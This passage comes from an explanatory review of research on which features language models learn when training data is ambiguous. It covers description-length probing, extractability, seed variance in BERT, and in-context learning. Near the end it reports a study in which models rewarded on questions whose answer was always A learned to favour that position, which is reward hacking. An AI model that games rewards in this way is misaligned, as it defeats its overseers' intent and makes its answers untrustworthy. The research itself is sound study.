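TP and TN count the "yes" and "no" answers that match the linguistic feature, and FP and FN count the "yes" and "no" answers that don't. The *linguistic bias score* is 1 for a model that always follows the linguistic feature and −1 for one that always follows the surface feature. Suppose a model matches the linguistic feature on 90 of 100 conflict sentences where the right answer is "yes" and on 70 of 100 where it is "no". Its score is 6,000 / 9,798, or 0.61, and its cue preference for the linguistic feature is 80%. A model that answers "yes" to every conflict sentence has no preference by this measure and counts as 0.

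As a control, Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned each model on each feature alone and excluded results where the model failed. They also ran versions of each task in which conflict sentences, labeled by the linguistic feature, replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training set. The whole study took 3,471 fine-tuning runs.

### How preference changed with pretraining

| Words of pretraining | Preference with no conflict sentences in training | Share of conflict sentences at which the linguistic feature took over |
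|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Surface | More than 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Surface | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Surface | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Mixed, often linguistic | Already changing at 0% |

Only RoBERTa-base regularly followed the linguistic feature when the training set was fully confounded, and even it followed the surface feature much of the time. It usually did not rely on whether a sentence contained "the", although this word identified every positive example. When the surface feature was title case, with words capitalized throughout the sentence, models followed it far more often than grammar. But most models followed grammar over sentence length even without conflict sentences in training, so a surface feature is not always more available to a model than a linguistic one.

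Most models passed the controls after little pretraining, though two of the linguistic features needed about 100 million words. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that models learn to represent linguistic features early but need much more text to learn that these features matter. But passing a control only shows that a model can learn a feature, and doesn't show how quickly. A model might need 50 examples to learn about "the" and 5,000 to learn about the main verb, and still pass both controls. Further pretraining could then change the model's preference just by making the linguistic feature easier to learn.

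The models pretrained on 1 billion and 30 billion words differ in more than the amount of text. RoBERTa-base, the 30-billion-word model, is a single model from another group, and its pretraining text included news and web pages as well as the books and encyclopedia articles used for the other models. The fine-tuning runs for each task used different learning rates, so they don't isolate the effect of the seed.

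*On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) gives a theoretical reason why learning to fill in hidden words might weaken a model's preference for surface cues. Suppose one word strongly predicts the label, while the rest of the sentence predicts it perfectly. When pretraining hides that word, the model has to predict it from the rest of the sentence, so it learns contextual features that a classifier can later use in place of the word. This might also explain why models still tended to use title case, since hiding one word leaves the capitals of the others visible.

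### Counting the bits a feature costs

Two features can both be highly decodable even if one takes far more examples to learn. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that captures this difference. Imagine a sender who knows the label of every sentence and a receiver who has only the sentences. The *description length* of a feature is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels:

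1. The sender transmits a first block of labels without any compression, at 1 bit per yes-or-no label.
2. Sender and receiver train identical classifiers on those labels.
3. The sender encodes the next block with the classifier's predictions. A label to which the classifier gives probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits.
4. Both retrain on all the labels so far and repeat the process until none remain.

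The total is

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ₊₁),

where *t*₁ is the size of the first block, *K* the number of possible labels, and *p*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ₊₁) the probability that a classifier trained on the first *i* blocks gives to all the labels in the next one.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 sentences:

| Sentences | Surface feature: bits per label | Surface feature: total | Linguistic feature: bits per label | Linguistic feature: total |
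|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.6 | 120 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.01 | 6 | 0.1 | 60 |
| All | | 136 | | 370 |

The classifier eventually predicts both features well, but the linguistic feature requires 370 bits and the surface feature requires 136. Marty and colleagues measure a feature's complexity as its total minus the bits that a fully trained network would still need.

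Voita and Titov found a case in which accuracy and description length ranked two tasks differently. They trained classifiers on activations from the lowest layer of the language model ELMo. The classifiers predicted real parts of speech with 93.7% accuracy, and tags assigned at random to each word in the vocabulary with 96.3%. However, the description length was about 173,000 bits for the real tags and 302,000 for the random ones. The classifier could memorise the random tags, but it needed more examples to do so.

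Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, used description length to forecast which feature a model would follow. For each pair of features they calculated

relative extractability = *L*(surface) / *L*(linguistic).

A ratio above 1 means the linguistic feature is easier to learn. In the invented example, the ratio is 136/370, or about 0.37. Lovering and colleagues let all of a model's weights change during these measurements, so extractability here means how quickly the whole pretrained model learns a feature, not how well the feature can be decoded from frozen activations. They also measured each feature separately, so the forecast isn't circular.

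The ratio varies greatly with the surface feature. One task was to judge whether a sentence's verb agrees with its subject. When grammatical sentences always began with words such as "often", BERT, another pretrained transformer, needed 12 bits to learn this cue and 150 to learn agreement, a ratio of 0.08. When the verb in grammatical sentences also agreed with the nearest noun, BERT needed 305 bits to learn the nearest-noun cue and 113 to learn true agreement, a ratio of 2.7.

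### Combining extractability with the number of exceptions

Lovering and colleagues tested the forecast on 20 pairs of features. They fine-tuned each model on 2,000 sentences, half grammatical with the surface feature and half ungrammatical without it. They replaced between 0% and 50% of this set with ungrammatical sentences that had the surface feature, which are exceptions to the rule that the feature marks a grammatical sentence. For each pair, they recorded the smallest share of exceptions at which the model made almost no errors. They used three seeds.

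If the forecast is right, a higher ratio should go with fewer exceptions. The table gives rank correlations with the share of exceptions needed.

| Model | Relative extractability | Description length of surface feature alone | Description length of linguistic feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.71 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 | 0.14 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.27 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.08 |

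When the linguistic feature was extractable enough relative to the surface feature, models followed it even if no training examples separated the two. Relative extractability therefore helps predict both which feature a model will follow without such examples and how many of them are needed to change the outcome.

For RoBERTa and GPT-2, though, the ratio predicted the result only slightly better than the surface feature's description length alone. The choice of features may explain this. For BERT, the description lengths of the surface features ranged from 12 to 3,421 bits, while those of the linguistic features ranged only from 93 to 443. Most of the variation in the ratio therefore came from the surface features. Showing how much each part of the ratio matters would require linguistic features with a wider range of description lengths.

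Very large description lengths are also unreliable, because they show that a feature is hard to learn but not how hard. In Lovering and colleagues' related test with number sequences, encoding 200,000 yes-or-no labels for the hardest feature took almost 398,000 bits, about twice as many as sending them uncompressed. Classifiers trained on the first small blocks had become confident in wrong answers, which take many bits to correct.

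Another weakness is that the sentence experiments tested only one kind of conflict, ungrammatical sentences that have the surface feature, so a model that requires both features would get a perfect score.

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested both kinds of conflict. They used reinforcement learning to fine-tune GPT-2 to continue film reviews. In one task, the prompt began with a rating, and the model earned a high reward for positive text if the rating was above 6 out of 10 and for negative text otherwise. The surface cue was the word "review" before the rating. When the cue and the intended feature always agreed in training, the average reward on prompts where they conflicted rose with how easily the model could extract the intended feature relative to the cue.

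The model needed more exceptions for harder features, as Lovering and colleagues had found. From the easiest to the hardest of three tasks, it needed them in 1%, 5% and 50% of training prompts to earn high reward when only the surface cue was present. When only the intended feature was present, exceptions reliably helped in the rating task, but results in most of the others were mixed. Those models may have learned to require both features, or to treat each type of prompt separately. A model can therefore stop relying on a surface cue without learning to follow the intended feature when that cue is absent. Cruz and colleagues discarded runs that performed badly on prompts with neither feature, so the results describe only the more successful runs.

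### A hundred fine-tuning runs of BERT

Three seeds are too few to show how much the preferred feature varies between runs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times, varying only the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

The task was *natural language inference*, deciding whether one sentence implies another. The training data came from MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. The conflict test, HANS, includes pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". A model that relies on word overlap would predict that the first sentence implies the second because they share all their words, but it doesn't, because the subject and object are swapped.

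All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI sentences. Any two of them gave the same label to 93.1% of these examples on average. Their accuracy on sentences where overlap gave the wrong answer varied far more:

| Type of conflict sentence | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 points |
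| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 points |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 points |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |
| All five types | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 points |

Every model was 93% to 98% accurate when overlap gave the right answer. The models with higher scores on conflict sentences had therefore not simply become less likely to label one sentence as implying another.

The last row also helps show whether a seed that leads a model to favour one feature on some test items does so on others, which the 50 picture triples of Ritter and colleagues left open. The standard deviation of a model's average score over the five sentence types would be about 6 points if the scores were unrelated and 13 if they were perfectly correlated. The observed 12 points imply an average correlation of about 0.8 between the types, so a seed that led to less reliance on overlap in one type generally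 did so in the others too.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of these models by Juneja and colleagues, who found that models that scored better on overlap sentences lay in separate low-loss regions of parameter space from those that scored worse. This also suggests that the seeds led to different solutions, not just different errors on individual sentences.

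The cues were not equally predictive, however. Lovering and colleagues cite a count in which 90% of the MNLI training pairs with complete word overlap had the label "entailment". The other 10% were exceptions that favoured grammar, and the seed may have influenced how much each model learned from them. McCoy and colleagues suspected that models would vary even more if each were also pretrained separately.

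### Two features in the same prompt

Language models can also learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights, which is called *in-context learning*. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) prompted two versions of GPT-3 with sets of 16 examples in which two features always agreed. In one task, the examples were positive film reviews labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews labelled 0. The researchers then asked the models to label reviews in which the features conflicted, such as positive restaurant reviews. Each result is an average over three random samples of prompt examples, tested on 1,200 conflict cases.

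Both models followed sentiment far more often than topic, length or punctuation. They differed on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence implies another. The table shows how often each model followed a rival feature instead of implication.

| Rival feature | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Government text or fiction | 87.9% | 28.7% |
| Government text or telephone conversation | 89.1% | 39.5% |
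| Length of the second sentence | 52.3% | 27.3% |
| Negation in the second sentence | 41.9% | 34.7% |
| Word overlap | 69.5% | 39.2% |

The second model was trained to follow instructions, and that training may have included similar tasks. If so, the model could have recognised a familiar task in the examples without inferring the rule from them. The two models also had different pretraining data, so instruction training may not explain the whole difference.

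Si and colleagues next tried to steer the models. When they replaced the labels 0 and 1 with words that named the type of text, text-davinci-002's preference for using the type of text (government or fiction) rose from 28.7% to 95.5%. Word overlap was much harder to promote. Even when half of the 16 examples contradicted entailment and supported overlap, the model followed overlap on only 51.9% of conflict cases. By comparison, ten exceptions among 10,000 training sentences made RoBERTa-base follow irregular past-tense verbs instead of title case. Fine-tuning took RoBERTa-base through its examples five times and changed its weights, so a few exceptions could have more effect.

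Si and colleagues point out that extractability doesn't transfer easily to in-context learning, because description length measures how quickly a model learns through training. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) notes that research on in-context learning had largely ignored length as a surface cue, although it was a well-known problem in fine-tuned models.

### Ambiguous training of larger models

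*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) applies the confounded design to motives. The researchers further pretrained GLM-4.5-Air, a large open-weight model, on 190 million tokens about a set of principles called the Charter. They then fine-tuned it on cases in which following the Charter and maximising profit always led to the same action. When the two conflicted, the model followed the Charter 90% of the time. Small amounts of fine-tuning data that contradicted the Charter weakened this effect. As with RoBERTa, pretraining text influenced which of two equally predictive features the model used, and a few exceptions could still change the outcome.

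Reward can also teach a model to use an answer's position instead of its content. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), language models earned rewards on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A, so choosing A was as successful as choosing the correct answer. The models learned to favour that position, including on types of question that were not in the training data. Further training with balanced positions reversed the change, but unevenly. Position is probably much more available than the correct answer, because a model can choose A without understanding the question.

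Larger models don't necessarily avoid such cues. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compares three sizes of the Tülu 3 language model, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same examples. These examples contained accidental correlations. For instance, the phrase "Write a Python function" tended to appear with answers that gave the code without an introduction. The smallest model learned such correlations most consistently, but all three did so to a significant degree.

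When training examples fit several rules, a designer can sometimes resolve the ambiguity by stating the intended rule. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) adds a description of the task as a training signal alongside mathematical examples that are ambiguous in this way. The model still learns from the examples how to carry out the operation, and the description helps determine which rule it learns.

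The same ambiguity affects *reward models*, networks that learn from people's choices between two outputs and then supply the reward for training another model. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) describes a person who chooses objects by size when size and colour are perfectly correlated. A reward model can then predict every choice from colour alone. Adding the person's reason to each choice significantly reduced this kind of confusion. Text has similar confounds, and *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) creates them by inserting an irrelevant detail, such as a date, into the preferred answers.

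Partial correlations are probably more common in practice. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) uses four training sets that differ in the correlation between an answer's truthfulness and how well it follows instructions. Its reward models are small networks trained on the activations of Llama-3-8B, whose weights stay fixed. Each run takes little compute, so the design would suit a study with many seeds, although it could not show how the seed affects fine-tuning of the language model itself.

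Few studies of large models use many seeds. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) uses three and attributes this scarcity to the cost of fine-tuning. Even *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), which studies variation between fine-tuning runs, uses only five, and it tests the resulting models on standard benchmarks rather than conflict examples.

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) examined 25 reward models, an unusually large number for such a study. The models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data but disagreed on data of a different kind. Pairs of models with different pretraining seeds agreed substantially less than pairs that shared one. This matches what McCoy and colleagues suspected about BERT. If it holds more widely, experiments that repeat only the fine-tuning will underestimate how much the seed matters.
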